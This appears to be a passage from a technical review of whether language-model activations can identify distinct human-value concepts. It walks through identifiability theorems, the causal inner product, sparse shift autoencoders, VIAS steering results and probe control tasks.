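Each pair of tokens gives one such linear equation, so in networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, 2,048 pairs give 2,048 equations. If the difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, these equations imply that h₁(x) = Ah₂(x), where A is the same invertible matrix for every text.

The diversity condition requires enough independent difference vectors. Meeting it takes at least one more token than there are neurons, and language models have tens of thousands of tokens. Roeder and colleagues call the condition a mild assumption because randomly initialised token vectors fail it with probability zero.

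An observer who has only the activations cannot rule out curved blends, such as the rotated percentiles of Locatello and colleagues, because they fit the evidence perfectly. The next-token probabilities rule them out, because a curved function of the activation would give different log ratios. But A can be any invertible matrix, so linear blends remain. For example, "care plus fairness" and fairness still describe the network as well as care and fairness do.

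The predictions fix some readouts exactly. In the example, every network with the same predictions has a log ratio of c for "kind" to "the" and c − f for "kind" to "fair". The predictions give no basis for calling one of these a value and the other a blend.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They looked for linear maps to align the activations of each pair of models, in the last layer and in three earlier ones. The last layers matched much better than the earlier ones, which fits a theorem that covers only the last layer. The experiment did not fully meet the theorem's conditions, since the models differ in width and do not make identical predictions.

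### Parts of the activation that do not affect predictions

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) drop the diversity condition and let the two networks have different widths. If the example gains a third neuron, and all three tokens have a zero there, that neuron can hold the square of fairness, the length of the text or anything else without changing any prediction. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions without having linearly related activations in that neuron.

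Next-token prediction still constrains the rest of the activation. Marconato and colleagues project the activations and the differences between token vectors onto the subspaces that affect the scores. Two networks make the same predictions exactly when matching invertible linear maps relate one network's projections to the other's. The subspaces also have the same number of dimensions in both networks.

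They then ask which linear patterns all such networks share. In many models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the subspace that affects predictions, the two are parallel exactly when the log ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" as the next word is a constant multiple of the corresponding log ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest", whatever text comes before. This condition depends only on the predictions, so among networks with the same predictions, either all have the pattern or none do.

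A similar result covers linear probes. Suppose someone appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text. In some networks, the part of the activation after the question that determines the relative probability of "yes" and "no" is a linear function of the activation before the question, plus a constant. A linear probe on the earlier activation can then reproduce the probability that the network answers "yes" rather than "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that if one network has this property, all networks with the same predictions have it, provided the relevant directions lie in the subspace that affects predictions.

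The question could also be "Is this outcome fair?" If a linear probe matched the network's own answers to that question, the probe would not be an accident of one training run. But another probe might match the network's answers to "Is this outcome fair or caring?" just as exactly. The result therefore concerns what a linear probe can read and does not establish which readouts correspond to single values.

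Both theorems require the two networks to make exactly the same predictions. Networks trained to perfection on the same texts would meet this condition if they could represent the true distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues doubt that they can, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, while many sequences never occur. Predictions that are close by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, are not enough either. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, cite a 2025 proof by Nielsen and colleagues that a small divergence does not guarantee similar last-layer activations.

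### From activations to latent concepts

These theorems relate networks to one another, not to values. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adds a model of where text comes from, in which latent concepts generate both the text so far and the next token. Each concept has a finite number of settings. The concepts may influence one another in any pattern, so correlated values are not a problem here, although they were for independent component analysis.

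Call one complete setting of all the concepts a configuration. If care and fairness are each either present or absent, there are four: neither, care only, fairness only, and both. Liu and colleagues prove that

h(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of each configuration's probability given the text, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. A network that has learned only to predict the next token therefore encodes, in linearly mixed form, how probable each configuration is.

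The proof assumes that the network has learned the true next-token probabilities and satisfies the diversity condition. It also needs three assumptions about text:

- The text and the next token together almost determine the configuration.
- The tokens used in the diversity condition carry nearly the same information about the configuration.
- Once the text is known, exchanging one of these tokens for another barely changes the log probability of any configuration.

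The second assumption is delicate because the entries of A come from differences in what these tokens reveal about the configuration. The tokens must differ enough to make A informative but little enough for the error to vanish. Liu and colleagues find the assumption plausible because each concept can produce many different tokens. They report that simulations and tests on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families agree with the theorem.

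Even if every assumption holds, the matrix A mixes the log probabilities, and it has one column for each configuration of values. Ten values that are each present or absent have 1,024 configurations. Twenty have over a million, and no linear map could recover a million separate numbers from 2,048 neurons.

The formula also refers only to configurations, and different concepts can define the same configurations. If we replace "fairness" with "exactly one of care and fairness", this new concept and care still distinguish the same four configurations, so the equation holds for both pairs. The theorem connects activations to whatever generated the text, but it doesn't determine how to divide that source into values.

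The theorem helps explain why a difference of means works. If two texts differ in only one concept, subtracting their activations removes b and leaves A multiplied by the change in the log probabilities. Researchers must still find such texts without help from the theorem.

### Agreement between training runs

Axes are not necessarily real just because several training runs produce them. Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that people confuse when they make this inference.

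A representation is statistically identifiable if any two networks that reach the lowest possible training loss have the same representation, up to a simple transformation T and an error of at most ε:

‖h₁(x) − T(h₂(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every text x.

It is structurally identifiable if each such network's representation matches the true latent factors z(x), again up to a simple transformation and a small error:

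‖T(h(x)) − z(x)‖ ≤ ε for almost every text x.

Each claim needs a definition of which transformations count as simple. The definition might include all invertible linear maps, only rigid transformations (rotations, reflections and shifts), or only changes in the order and signs of the coordinates.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two representations that both match the truth also match each other, as long as the allowed transformations cannot magnify errors without limit. The converse does not hold, as Nelson and colleagues show with the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. With enough data, every fit gives the same line, but that line does not match the curve.

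Repeated training runs can agree on axes that blend distinct values. In the earlier example of correlated care and fairness, a method that looks for independent factors returns their sum and their difference on every run, because the correlation is in the texts. A researcher who found these two axes in all of twenty trained networks would have strong evidence of statistical identifiability, but each axis would still mix care with fairness. Repeated training can rule out a result caused by the random seed, but not an error that comes from the texts or the method. The same applies when sparse autoencoders return similar directions from run to run.

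In language models, even statistical agreement on individual axes appears weak. Nelson and colleagues tried to align the last-layer activations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using four kinds of transformation. They measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the distance between the two activations farthest apart.

| Transformation | Average error |
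|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons and change signs | 0.219 |
| Apply independent component analysis to each network, then reorder and change signs | 0.202 |
| Rotate, reflect and rescale | 0.150 |
| Any linear map | 0.131 |

Independent component analysis should have found the same axes in both copies if the activations had stable independent components, but it achieved only 25% of the best rotation's improvement. For two pairs of masked autoencoders, networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, it achieved 59% and 38%.

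Nelson and colleagues also prove a structural result, but its conditions are far from those of a language model. The true factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must barely distort distances, and the network must rebuild its input perfectly.

### Why predictions do not fix angles

The choice of A directly affects the cosines that researchers often report between value vectors. The table compares the two versions of the three-token network.

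| | Original network | Transformed network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (c + f, f) | (c, f) |
| Care vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fairness vector | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between them | 0.71 | 0 |
| Care readout | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Care readout · care vector | 1 | 1 |
| Care readout · fairness vector | 0 | 0 |
| Scores of "the", "kind", "fair" | 0, c, f | 0, c, f |

Networks that make identical predictions can have different cosines between their care and fairness vectors, so predictions alone cannot determine that cosine. An invertible matrix can map any two linearly independent vectors to any other linearly independent pair, so the cosine can be 0 in one equivalent network, 0.99 in another and −0.99 in a third.

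The product of a readout with a value vector does not depend on the coordinates, because A cancels as it did in the scores. For the care readout and the fairness vector, this product measures how much the care score changes when someone adds the fairness vector to the activation. The zero in the table means that the care score does not change in either version. Researchers can therefore use these products to report how much two values interfere.

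A trained probe meets this standard only approximately. Most training procedures penalise large weights, and Yao and colleagues point out that this penalty depends on lengths. A probe retrained in the new coordinates will therefore give a somewhat different readout from the old probe transformed into those coordinates.

### The angles of one particular network

A researcher studies one network, not a class of equivalent ones, so the cosine between two of its vectors has a definite value. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they add that the value describes only that network and the training run that produced it. To draw a more general conclusion, such as that language models treat care and fairness as related, a researcher has to show that the cosine is stable across seeds and training runs. Yao and colleagues say that researchers rarely do this.

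Real networks may also have less freedom than the theorems allow. Marconato and colleagues let h and g be any functions, whereas a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, can compute only some of them. For instance, many transformers rescale each activation to a standard size just before the last step, and an arbitrary matrix A would not preserve that size.

Yao and colleagues describe one place where a transformer does have the full freedom. Its attention heads, which move information between tokens, compare tokens by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. In ordinary attention, an invertible matrix can move between queries and keys just as it can between h and g, so angles among the queries or among the keys don't affect what the network computes. This freedom does not extend to the residual stream, the running activation to which each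 layer adds its output. Researchers usually extract vectors for distinct values from that stream.

Some evidence suggests that training also narrows the choice among equivalent networks. Marconato and colleagues observe parallel vectors in plots of whole activations, where their theorem would allow unlimited distortion. They suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may favour some of the equivalent networks over others. Results from the two copies of Pythia-160M are consistent with this. A rotation with rescaling, which preserves angles, aligned them with an error of 0.150, and allowing any linear map reduced the error only to 0.131. But this is a single pair of small models tested on their own training data. The errors are also fractions of the largest distance between activations, so they may be sizeable compared with typical distances.

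### Whether later layers hold earlier ones in place

Most experiments on values use middle layers, which the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not cover. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under one condition, a middle layer's representation is nearly the same in every optimally trained network, up to a rigid transformation. The condition is that the remaining layers stretch or shrink the distance between any two nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L, where L is small. Rigid transformations preserve angles, so cosines between value vectors would be nearly fixed as well.

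The argument takes two networks with the same outputs. Starting from an activation in the first network, follow its later layers forward to the output, then follow the second network's later layers backward from that output. The result is the second network's activation for the same text. Each half of the journey changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole changes them by at most (1 + L)². A theorem in geometry then guarantees that a map that nearly preserves distances lies close to a rigid one. The error is at most

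c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where Δ is the distance between the two activations farthest apart and c depends on the number of dimensions.

For three dimensions, c is about 18.8. If the later layers change distances by at most 1%, the bound is 2.7Δ, which is larger than the whole cloud of activations, so it guarantees nothing. The bound falls below a tenth of Δ only if the later layers change distances by no more than about one part in 70,000. The constant does not shrink with more dimensions, so the guarantee for 2,048 neurons is no better. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound. In small autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits, Nelson and colleagues found that representations from different runs agreed more closely when the decoder distorted distances less.

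It is not known whether transformers come close to meeting the condition, which Nelson and colleagues call difficult to test. They argue that common training techniques push networks towards a state in which small changes keep their size from layer to layer, but this is indirect evidence. The theorem also assumes that the later layers are smooth and never map two different activations to the same output. Later layers violate this assumption if they discard information that no longer matters for the next token. A transformer's output at one token also depends on the activations of earlier tokens, so the theorem would have to apply to the activations of the whole sequence, but value experiments use one token's activation or an average.

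The extension to language models has another gap. Nelson and colleagues treat the last-layer activation as the output and note that it is the same in all optimal networks up to a linear map. But the proof needs equal outputs, and the theorem's conclusion can fail without them. In the three-token network, if the layer of interest is the last layer, no later layers distort anything and L is zero. The theorem would then make the activations in the two versions of the network exact rotations of each other, but no rotation maps (c + f, f) to (c, f).

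One repair is to treat the scores relative to "the" as the output, since these are equal in both versions. The last step then counts as one of the later layers. In the original version, this step multiplies some distances by 1.62 and others by 0.62, so L is 0.62 and the theorem no longer rules out the difference. In a language model, the token vectors would then have to preserve distances, like the later layers.

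### The causal inner product

If predictions do not determine the angles between representations, a researcher can choose a geometry and justify it. Park and colleagues propose the causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female).

An inner product can be written as vᵀMw, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. In the original two-neuron network, let M have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The care vector (1, 0) and the fairness vector (1, 1) are orthogonal under this inner product. Multiplying by M turns the care vector into the care readout, (1, −1), and the fairness vector into the fairness readout, (0, 1). The same matrix thus converts the vectors that change each value into the readouts that measure it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this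 link between probing and steering as the purpose of the causal inner product.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same idea as a change of coordinates that places texts and tokens in one shared space. It notes that the model's predictions stay the same whichever matrix is used for this change, so they cannot show that the chosen matrix is correct.

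The inner product also cannot show that care and fairness are the right division. In the same network, "concern" and fairness have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. Any list of linearly independent vectors is orthogonal in some inner product. With 2,048 neurons, the matrix M that defines the inner product contains about 2.1 million adjustable numbers, while making ten values orthogonal imposes only 45 conditions, one for each pair.

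Orthogonality is therefore informative only if something other than the values themselves determines M. Park and colleagues estimate M from the token vectors by whitening, which makes the vectors' coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. They can then check whether separable concepts are orthogonal. But near-orthogonality can arise by chance in high dimensions, as noted earlier, and Yao and colleagues report the argument that whitening can itself produce it. A cosine near zero between care and fairness under this inner product would mean little unless the cosines for arbitrary pairs of words were clearly further from zero.

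## Examples and labels that can tell one value from another

A researcher who sees only a network's activations cannot rule out curved blends of values, and adding the next-token probabilities still leaves linear blends possible. To rule those out, the researcher needs information about the texts themselves, which machine learning researchers call supervision. This could be readers' ratings of how fair each text is, or just the knowledge that two texts differ in a few respects. The table compares what four kinds of supervision can determine when their assumptions hold.

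| Supervision | Example | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Readers rate every text for fairness | A readout for fairness |
| Auxiliary variable | Every text comes with its source, such as a court or a charity | All the factors, up to order and a separate rescaling of each |
| Concept-conditional data | One collection of texts selected for fairness, next to a general collection | The subspace for each selected concept, up to a linear map |
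| Pairs | Two texts that agree on some values, though nobody knows which | All the factors, up to order and a separate rescaling of each |

### Ratings fix a readout but not a vector

In the two-neuron network, a text with care c and fairness f has the activation (c + f, f). If readers rate care accurately, the care readout (1, −1) is the only linear function of the activation that matches their ratings on every text. The ratings do not determine the care vector, (1, 0). Adding it to an activation raises the readout by 1, but so does adding (0, −1), which also lowers fairness by 1.

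*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties that correspond to this difference. A learned factor is consistent with care if care never changes while the factor stays fixed. It is restricted to care if changing the factor alone changes nothing except care. Neither property implies the other, and disentanglement requires both. A description of the network that pairs the correct care readout with the vector (0, −1) is consistent but not restricted.

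A factor is restricted exactly when all the other factors, taken as a group, are consistent. Those other factors include tone, topic and length, so accurate ratings for all ten Schwartz values would not be enough to ensure that a value's factor is restricted. For example, the learned care factor could also make a text more formal, which could not be detected from value ratings.

Shu and colleagues also analyse weaker information, such as which of two texts is fairer, or that two texts share certain factors. Several weak sources can combine into a strong one. If one makes care and fairness consistent as a group, and another does the same for fairness and loyalty, then together they make fairness consistent by itself. Pairs can also be used to check a fairness readout without ratings, because two equally fair texts should get the same score however else they differ.

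### Texts from different sources

An auxiliary variable is something the researcher observes alongside each text, such as who published it. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that researchers can use such a variable to identify the factors even when a nonlinear function mixes them. The function must be one-to-one and the same for every source. The factors must be independent among texts from the same source, although they may be correlated across sources.

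If the source affects each of n factors through k numbers, the theorem also requires nk + 1 sources whose effects are not redundant. For ten values whose means and variances both depend on the source, that is 21 sources.

How the sources differ also matters. Suppose that care and fairness are independent Gaussians with variance 1 in court judgments, and that charity appeals have more care on average but are otherwise the same. The 45-degree blends u and v from the earlier example are then still independent within each source, so a researcher cannot rule them out. If the variance of care in charity appeals is 4 instead, the covariance of u and v there is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and a researcher who requires independence within each source can reject the blends. Khemakhem and colleagues prove more generally that if the factors are Gaussian and the source shifts only their means, a linear blend always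 remains possible.

On artificial data with five factors and 40 sources, the factors the method learned had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods without the auxiliary variable failed. An older method, which learns by predicting the source of each observation, failed when one factor was enough to identify the source, because it predicted accurately without separating the factors. A probe that sorts texts by source could likewise be accurate without separating the underlying factors.

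The assumption that values are independent within a source is doubtful for human values. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle are probably correlated within a single source, such as court judgments, as well as across all texts.

### Texts selected for one value

Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, compare a general collection of data with collections selected for one concept each. Suppose that a text enters the fairness collection with a probability that depends only on the gap between its fairness f and some target b. If p(z) is the density of the latent factors in the general collection, their density in the selected one is proportional to

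q(b − f)·p(z),

where q describes how strict the selection is. The ratio of the two densities depends on fairness alone. Comparing how common each activation is in the two collections therefore reveals fairness, even if care and fairness are correlated.

A difference of means does not separate correlated values. If care and fairness have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, texts with a fairness of 2 have an average care of 1.2. Their mean activation is then (3.2, 2) instead of the (2, 2) that fairness alone would produce, so the "fairness" vector tilts towards care.

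A probe can avoid this error. If two collections of equal size have fairness targets of 2 and −2, and q is Gaussian with variance σ², then the log odds that a text comes from the first collection are 4f/σ², which is linear in fairness and depends on nothing else. A linear probe trained to tell the collections apart would therefore learn the correct fairness readout.

This works only if texts are selected for fairness alone. If the person selecting them also prefers kind texts, the ratio depends on both values and the probe learns a blend of the two.

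### Pairs that agree on unknown factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) shows that training on pairs of images can get around the impossibility theorem. It came out a year after the theorem and shares some of the same researchers. The images in each pair have some factors in common and differ in the rest, and the method requires knowing only how many factors changed, not which ones. Pairs help because a blend of care and fairness changes whenever either value does, so a representation made of such blends shows more factors changing than really did.

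The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous and that a smooth, invertible function produces the images. It also requires that, when two pairs are drawn at random, each factor has some chance of being the only one unchanged in both. If care and fairness always stay the same together, care can never be the only unchanged factor, so the theorem does not apply.

Their algorithm encodes both images, finds the coordinates that differ least between them, and forces those coordinates to be equal. It estimates the number of changed factors from the data. In experiments covering more than 15,000 models and five sets of images, the method recovered the factors reliably. Unlike in their earlier study, the researchers did not need labels to find the good runs. But the theorem assumes that the factors are independent, so it does not apply to most lists of values.

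### Sparse Shift Autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models but drops the independence assumption. It assumes instead that the activation h is a linear function of the concepts, h = Az, where z lists how strongly each concept is present in the text.

The method starts from the difference between the network's activations on two texts. This difference equals A times the change in z, so every concept that is the same in both texts cancels out. Only the set V of concepts that change in at least one pair matters. The network may encode far more concepts than it has neurons, but the vectors for the concepts in V must be linearly independent, so V can't contain more concepts than there are neurons.

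An autoencoder then compresses each difference into a code with one number per concept in V, and rebuilds the difference from the code. Both steps are linear, apart from added constants. Suppose the changes in the concepts span all the dimensions of V, so that no fixed weighted sum of the changes is zero in every pair. Then the vector of each concept in V is a weighted sum of the differences, and an autoencoder that rebuilds every difference perfectly must also rebuild these vectors. With only one number per concept, it can do this only if the code is an invertible linear function of the true changes.

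At this stage the concepts are known up to a linear map, which is no better than what next-token predictions provide. Each learned vector could still change every value in V.

Joshi and colleagues remove this freedom by making the code sparse, so that on average it has no more nonzero entries than the number of concepts that really change. If half the pairs in the two-neuron network change only care and half change only fairness, every pair has one nonzero change when described in terms of care and fairness. When the pairs are described in terms of fairness and "concern", c + f, a pair that changes care still has one nonzero change, but a pair that changes fairness has two. The average is then 1.5, above the limit of one, so the constraint rules out concern, which did at least as well as care by every standard in the first section.

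### Which changes are enough

Sparsity selects the right description only if the pairs vary in the right way. Let S be the set of concepts that change in a given pair. The condition, called sufficient support variability, is that for every concept k in V,

⋃ {S : k ∉ S} = V \ {k}.

In words, the pairs that leave k unchanged must between them change every other concept.

Fairness and care fail this condition if they always change together, because no pair changes fairness while care stays fixed. Every pair then has two nonzero changes whether we describe it using care or concern, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either description. If the two changes are always in the same proportion, even the span condition fails, and the two values look like one.

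With three values, no pair needs to change only one of them. Suppose every pair changes exactly two of care, fairness and loyalty, and all three combinations are equally common. The table counts the nonzero changes under the true description and under one that replaces care with concern.

| What changes in the pair | Care, fairness, loyalty | Concern, fairness, loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 2 | 2 |
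| Care and loyalty | 2 | 2 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2.33 |

The pairs that leave care fixed change both fairness and loyalty, and the pairs that leave fairness or loyalty fixed likewise change the other two values. This satisfies the condition, so every blend of the values receives a higher penalty than the true values do. Ten values can also be separated using pairs that change nine at a time, provided that each value stays fixed in some pairs.

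If the pairs that change both care and loyalty are removed, fairness changes in every remaining pair. An entry for "fairness plus care" is then nonzero exactly as often as an entry for fairness, so the fairness readout can include any amount of care or loyalty. The readouts for care and loyalty are still correct, but their vectors can contain any amount of the fairness vector, which is itself correct. More generally, a factor that changes in every pair can contaminate the vectors of all the other values.

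The proof also requires the sizes of changes to vary continuously, so it does not cover values that are only present or absent. The sizes can be correlated, but one must not determine the other. If every pair that changes care and fairness raises one by exactly as much as it lowers the other, concern does not change in those pairs. The first entry in the right-hand column falls from 2 to 1, the average falls to 2, and the two descriptions tie. Texts that trade one value for its opposite might behave like this.

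Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They measured the average correlation between each concept and the entry of the code that matched it best. When each pair differed in one of two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90. A linear probe trained with labels scored 0.77, and a large ordinary sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations rather than differences, scored 0.58. The labeled probe scored higher than the method on more realistic data, with 1.00 against 0.71 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.90 against 0.62 on refusals. Several of the other test sets varied only one concept, so they could not test whether the method separates two, and none used a list of human values.

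The method also requires the number of varying concepts and the average number of changes per pair, which the theory takes as known. Joshi and colleagues chose the sparsity level by how well runs from different random seeds agreed, but such agreement is evidence of statistical rather than structural identifiability. When the code had more entries than there were varying concepts, the correlation with the true concepts fell substantially.

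They suggest that in practice any two texts from a dataset can form a pair. That would make the data easy to collect, but two unrelated texts can differ in almost any way. V could then contain more concepts than the layer has neurons, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

### Twenty-one organisational values

*VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of these ideas on a list of values. It uses 21 organisational values, including innovation, integrity and confidentiality, and three open models with 3.8 to 7.6 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each workplace scenario in the data has tags for the values it involves, usually several.

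They first had each model answer 3,000 scenarios twice, once with instructions to uphold all the values tagged in the scenario and once with instructions to violate them all. For each value, they averaged the difference in activations over the scenarios with that tag. The 21 resulting vectors were almost identical, with mean cosines of 0.94 for Qwen, 0.91 for Mistral and 0.94 for Phi. Their effective rank, which is 21 for orthogonal vectors and 1 for identical ones, was between 1.1 and 1.2.

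The support condition may explain this. The tags differ between scenarios, but every pair contrasts an answer that complies with one that does not, so general compliance can contaminate every value's vector. The measurements fit this explanation, since each vector had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.99 with the overall direction from violation to compliance. Mittal and colleagues also had a larger model write 50 new scenarios for each value, meant to involve that value alone. The vectors from these scenarios still lined up with the same general direction, because the answers still differed in whether they complied.

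Their proposed remedy, Value-Isolating Activation Steering (VIAS), omits one value at a time. One prompt lists all the values tagged for a scenario, and the other lists all but the target value. A language model acts as judge, and a pair survives only if it passes two tests:

- The answer to the full prompt complies with the target value, and the other answer does not.
- Both answers comply with at least half of the remaining values.

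Most pairs failed. Of about 2,965 candidates per model, 384 survived for Qwen, 753 for Phi and 803 for Mistral. The surviving pairs gave much more distinct vectors:

| | Mean absolute cosine, all values at once | Mean absolute cosine, one value omitted | Effective rank, one value omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.10 | 16.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | 0.45 | 3.6 |

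Low cosines do not prove that each vector represents a single value. Qwen's 384 pairs give only about 18 per value, and an average of 18 differences is noisy, which alone would lower the cosines. Mittal and colleagues call for controls with matched amounts of data. The filter is also loose, because an answer can pass even if it stops complying with up to half of the other values.

Mittal and colleagues directly tested whether the vectors could control each value separately, and the vectors failed. The researchers steered the models with each value's vector on 16 scenarios for that value, then divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average absolute change for the other values. The ratio would be well above 1 if each vector mainly affected its own value. It was −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. The negative ratios mean that compliance with the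 target value went down. Phi had the highest ratio although its vectors were the most similar, so the cosine similarities between vectors did not predict which model would be easiest to control.

Steering raised the share of scenarios in which a model complied with every tagged value. When the prompt also listed the values, steering raised this share from 67.4% to 69.6% for Qwen, from 72.1% to 75.2% for Mistral and from 60.5% to 72.6% for Phi. Only Phi's gain was statistically significant. These runs used one vector averaged over all the retained pairs, so they did not test whether steering can control a single value.

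The procedure depends on the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which both filtered the pairs and scored the final answers. A second model gave the same label as the judge in 87.6% of 41,376 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who work in mid-sized and large organisations also labelled 248 cases. Their kappas with the judge were 0.40 and 0.43, but only 0.25 with each other. People thus disagree about whether an answer upholds a value, and the filter keeps only pairs in which the judge's verdict on this changes. In some of those pairs, the judge's opinion probably changed more than the answer did.

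### Security, and the political left and right

When a prompt simply omits a value, the model can still write a quite different answer. Jin and colleagues controlled the content more tightly to stop their security examples from drifting towards digital and financial topics. They paired each text with a rewrite that expressed the opposite value, and told GPT-4o to keep the sentence structure, pronouns and scenario as close to the original as possible. In an ablation on Llama-2-7b-chat, vectors from these controlled pairs steered the model towards the intended values more successfully than vectors from uncontrolled texts.

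Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged 98%, 99% and 95% of them suitable. They checked whether each text fitted the value or its opposite, but not whether another value had changed too. "Freely" and "unpredictability" were among the most frequent words that appeared only in the texts against security. These words suggest that the rewritten texts gained self-direction or stimulation as they lost security, as Schwartz's circle would predict. If that happened in every pair, no analysis of the pairs could separate security from the absence of those values.

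Jin and colleagues also looked up which tokens each vector favours when applied to the model's output. The security vector in Llama-3-8B-Instruct favoured tokens such as "diligence" and "awareness", as well as "Installing" and "/security". They take these tokens as support for their vectors, but the last two look like remnants of the software sense of "security" that the rewriting was meant to remove.

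Sometimes the label itself is the blend. France's National Front, commonly described as far right, has supported left-leaning economic policies, so a single left–right label hides a disagreement between two scales. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, replace this label with four:

- economic (equality or markets)
- diplomatic (globe or nation)
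- civil (liberty or authority)
- social (progress or tradition)

Hu and colleagues built about 10,000 statements on 17 topics and extracted vectors from eight open models. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the vector for authority, a right-leaning position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector for a left-leaning one. At layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. They describe this as the concepts becoming disentangled in deeper layers. But the statements and the four labels were the same at both layers, so finer labels did not guarantee distinct vectors. The low correlation at layer 28 also doesn't show that four is the right number of axes, since "authority" might itself combine policing, religion and respect for parents.

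### Testing a labelled distinction

Supervised probes are an awkward way to learn a network's own values, because they can find a direction for almost any labelled distinction. A linear probe on d-dimensional activations can perfectly fit any assignment of two labels to d + 1 or fewer texts, unless the activations happen to line up in a special way. Jin and colleagues report that 100 pairs per value are sufficient, but the activations of Llama-2-7b have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe could fit those 200 texts just as well if their labels were random.

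A probe trained on labels assigned to texts at random will fail on new texts, but it can still succeed if the labels follow something that recurs, such as a word or a topic. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses this fact to test probes for grammar. Its control task gives every distinct word a random label, which the probe can learn only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

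A control task for loyalty could give every topic a random label, so that all texts about inheritance count as "loyal" and all texts about divorce as "disloyal". If a loyalty probe scored 90% and a probe trained on the random labels scored 85%, most of the first score could come from recognising topics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets such a small gap, or low selectivity, only as a failure to rule out spurious features.

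Critics have found problems with the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task with one fixed label per word is unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for such a task is one that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on the random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain no information about the random labels. That assumption is false when an activation identifies the word, because each word has a fixed label.

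Even a perfectly selective probe could be detecting a blend of care and fairness, because the blend is real information and not a memorised list. A better control lets the probe use the rival explanation and tests whether the real probe does better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control on probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it recover an answer. Activations from early steps succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, so that the control probe can use position but nothing else. The real probes beat it in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a measure where guessing scores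 0.5 and perfection 1.

The same design would work for values. A researcher could shuffle the fairness labels among texts with the same care rating and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. That probe could use the correlation between care and fairness but could not learn fairness itself. If a probe trained on the real fairness labels did no better, it would have been detecting care instead of fairness.

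Probes can also be tested in unfamiliar contexts, where a correlation that helped them on one set of texts may be absent. Hu and colleagues found that a single left–right probe did reasonably well on statements like those it was trained on, but its accuracy fell on questions from two political questionnaires, while the four finer probes remained accurate. This is good evidence that the single label had mixed several distinctions, which the ordinary test set had not revealed.

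Control tasks and new contexts cannot show that a researcher's list of values matches how the network divides them. In the two-neuron network, the readout (1, 0) gives concern exactly for every text in every context, so a probe trained on labels for concern would pass all these tests. A probe for care would also pass them.

A mismatch between human categories and recovered factors is easier to detect if the labels come last. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) starts from factors that another method has already recovered without labels, up to order and rescaling. It then uses labels only to match each human concept to a factor and to fit a curve between their scales. The paper also allows a concept to correspond to a group of factors. If readers' fairness ratings could be matched only to a pair of factors, the researcher would learn that the human category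 differs from the recovered factors.

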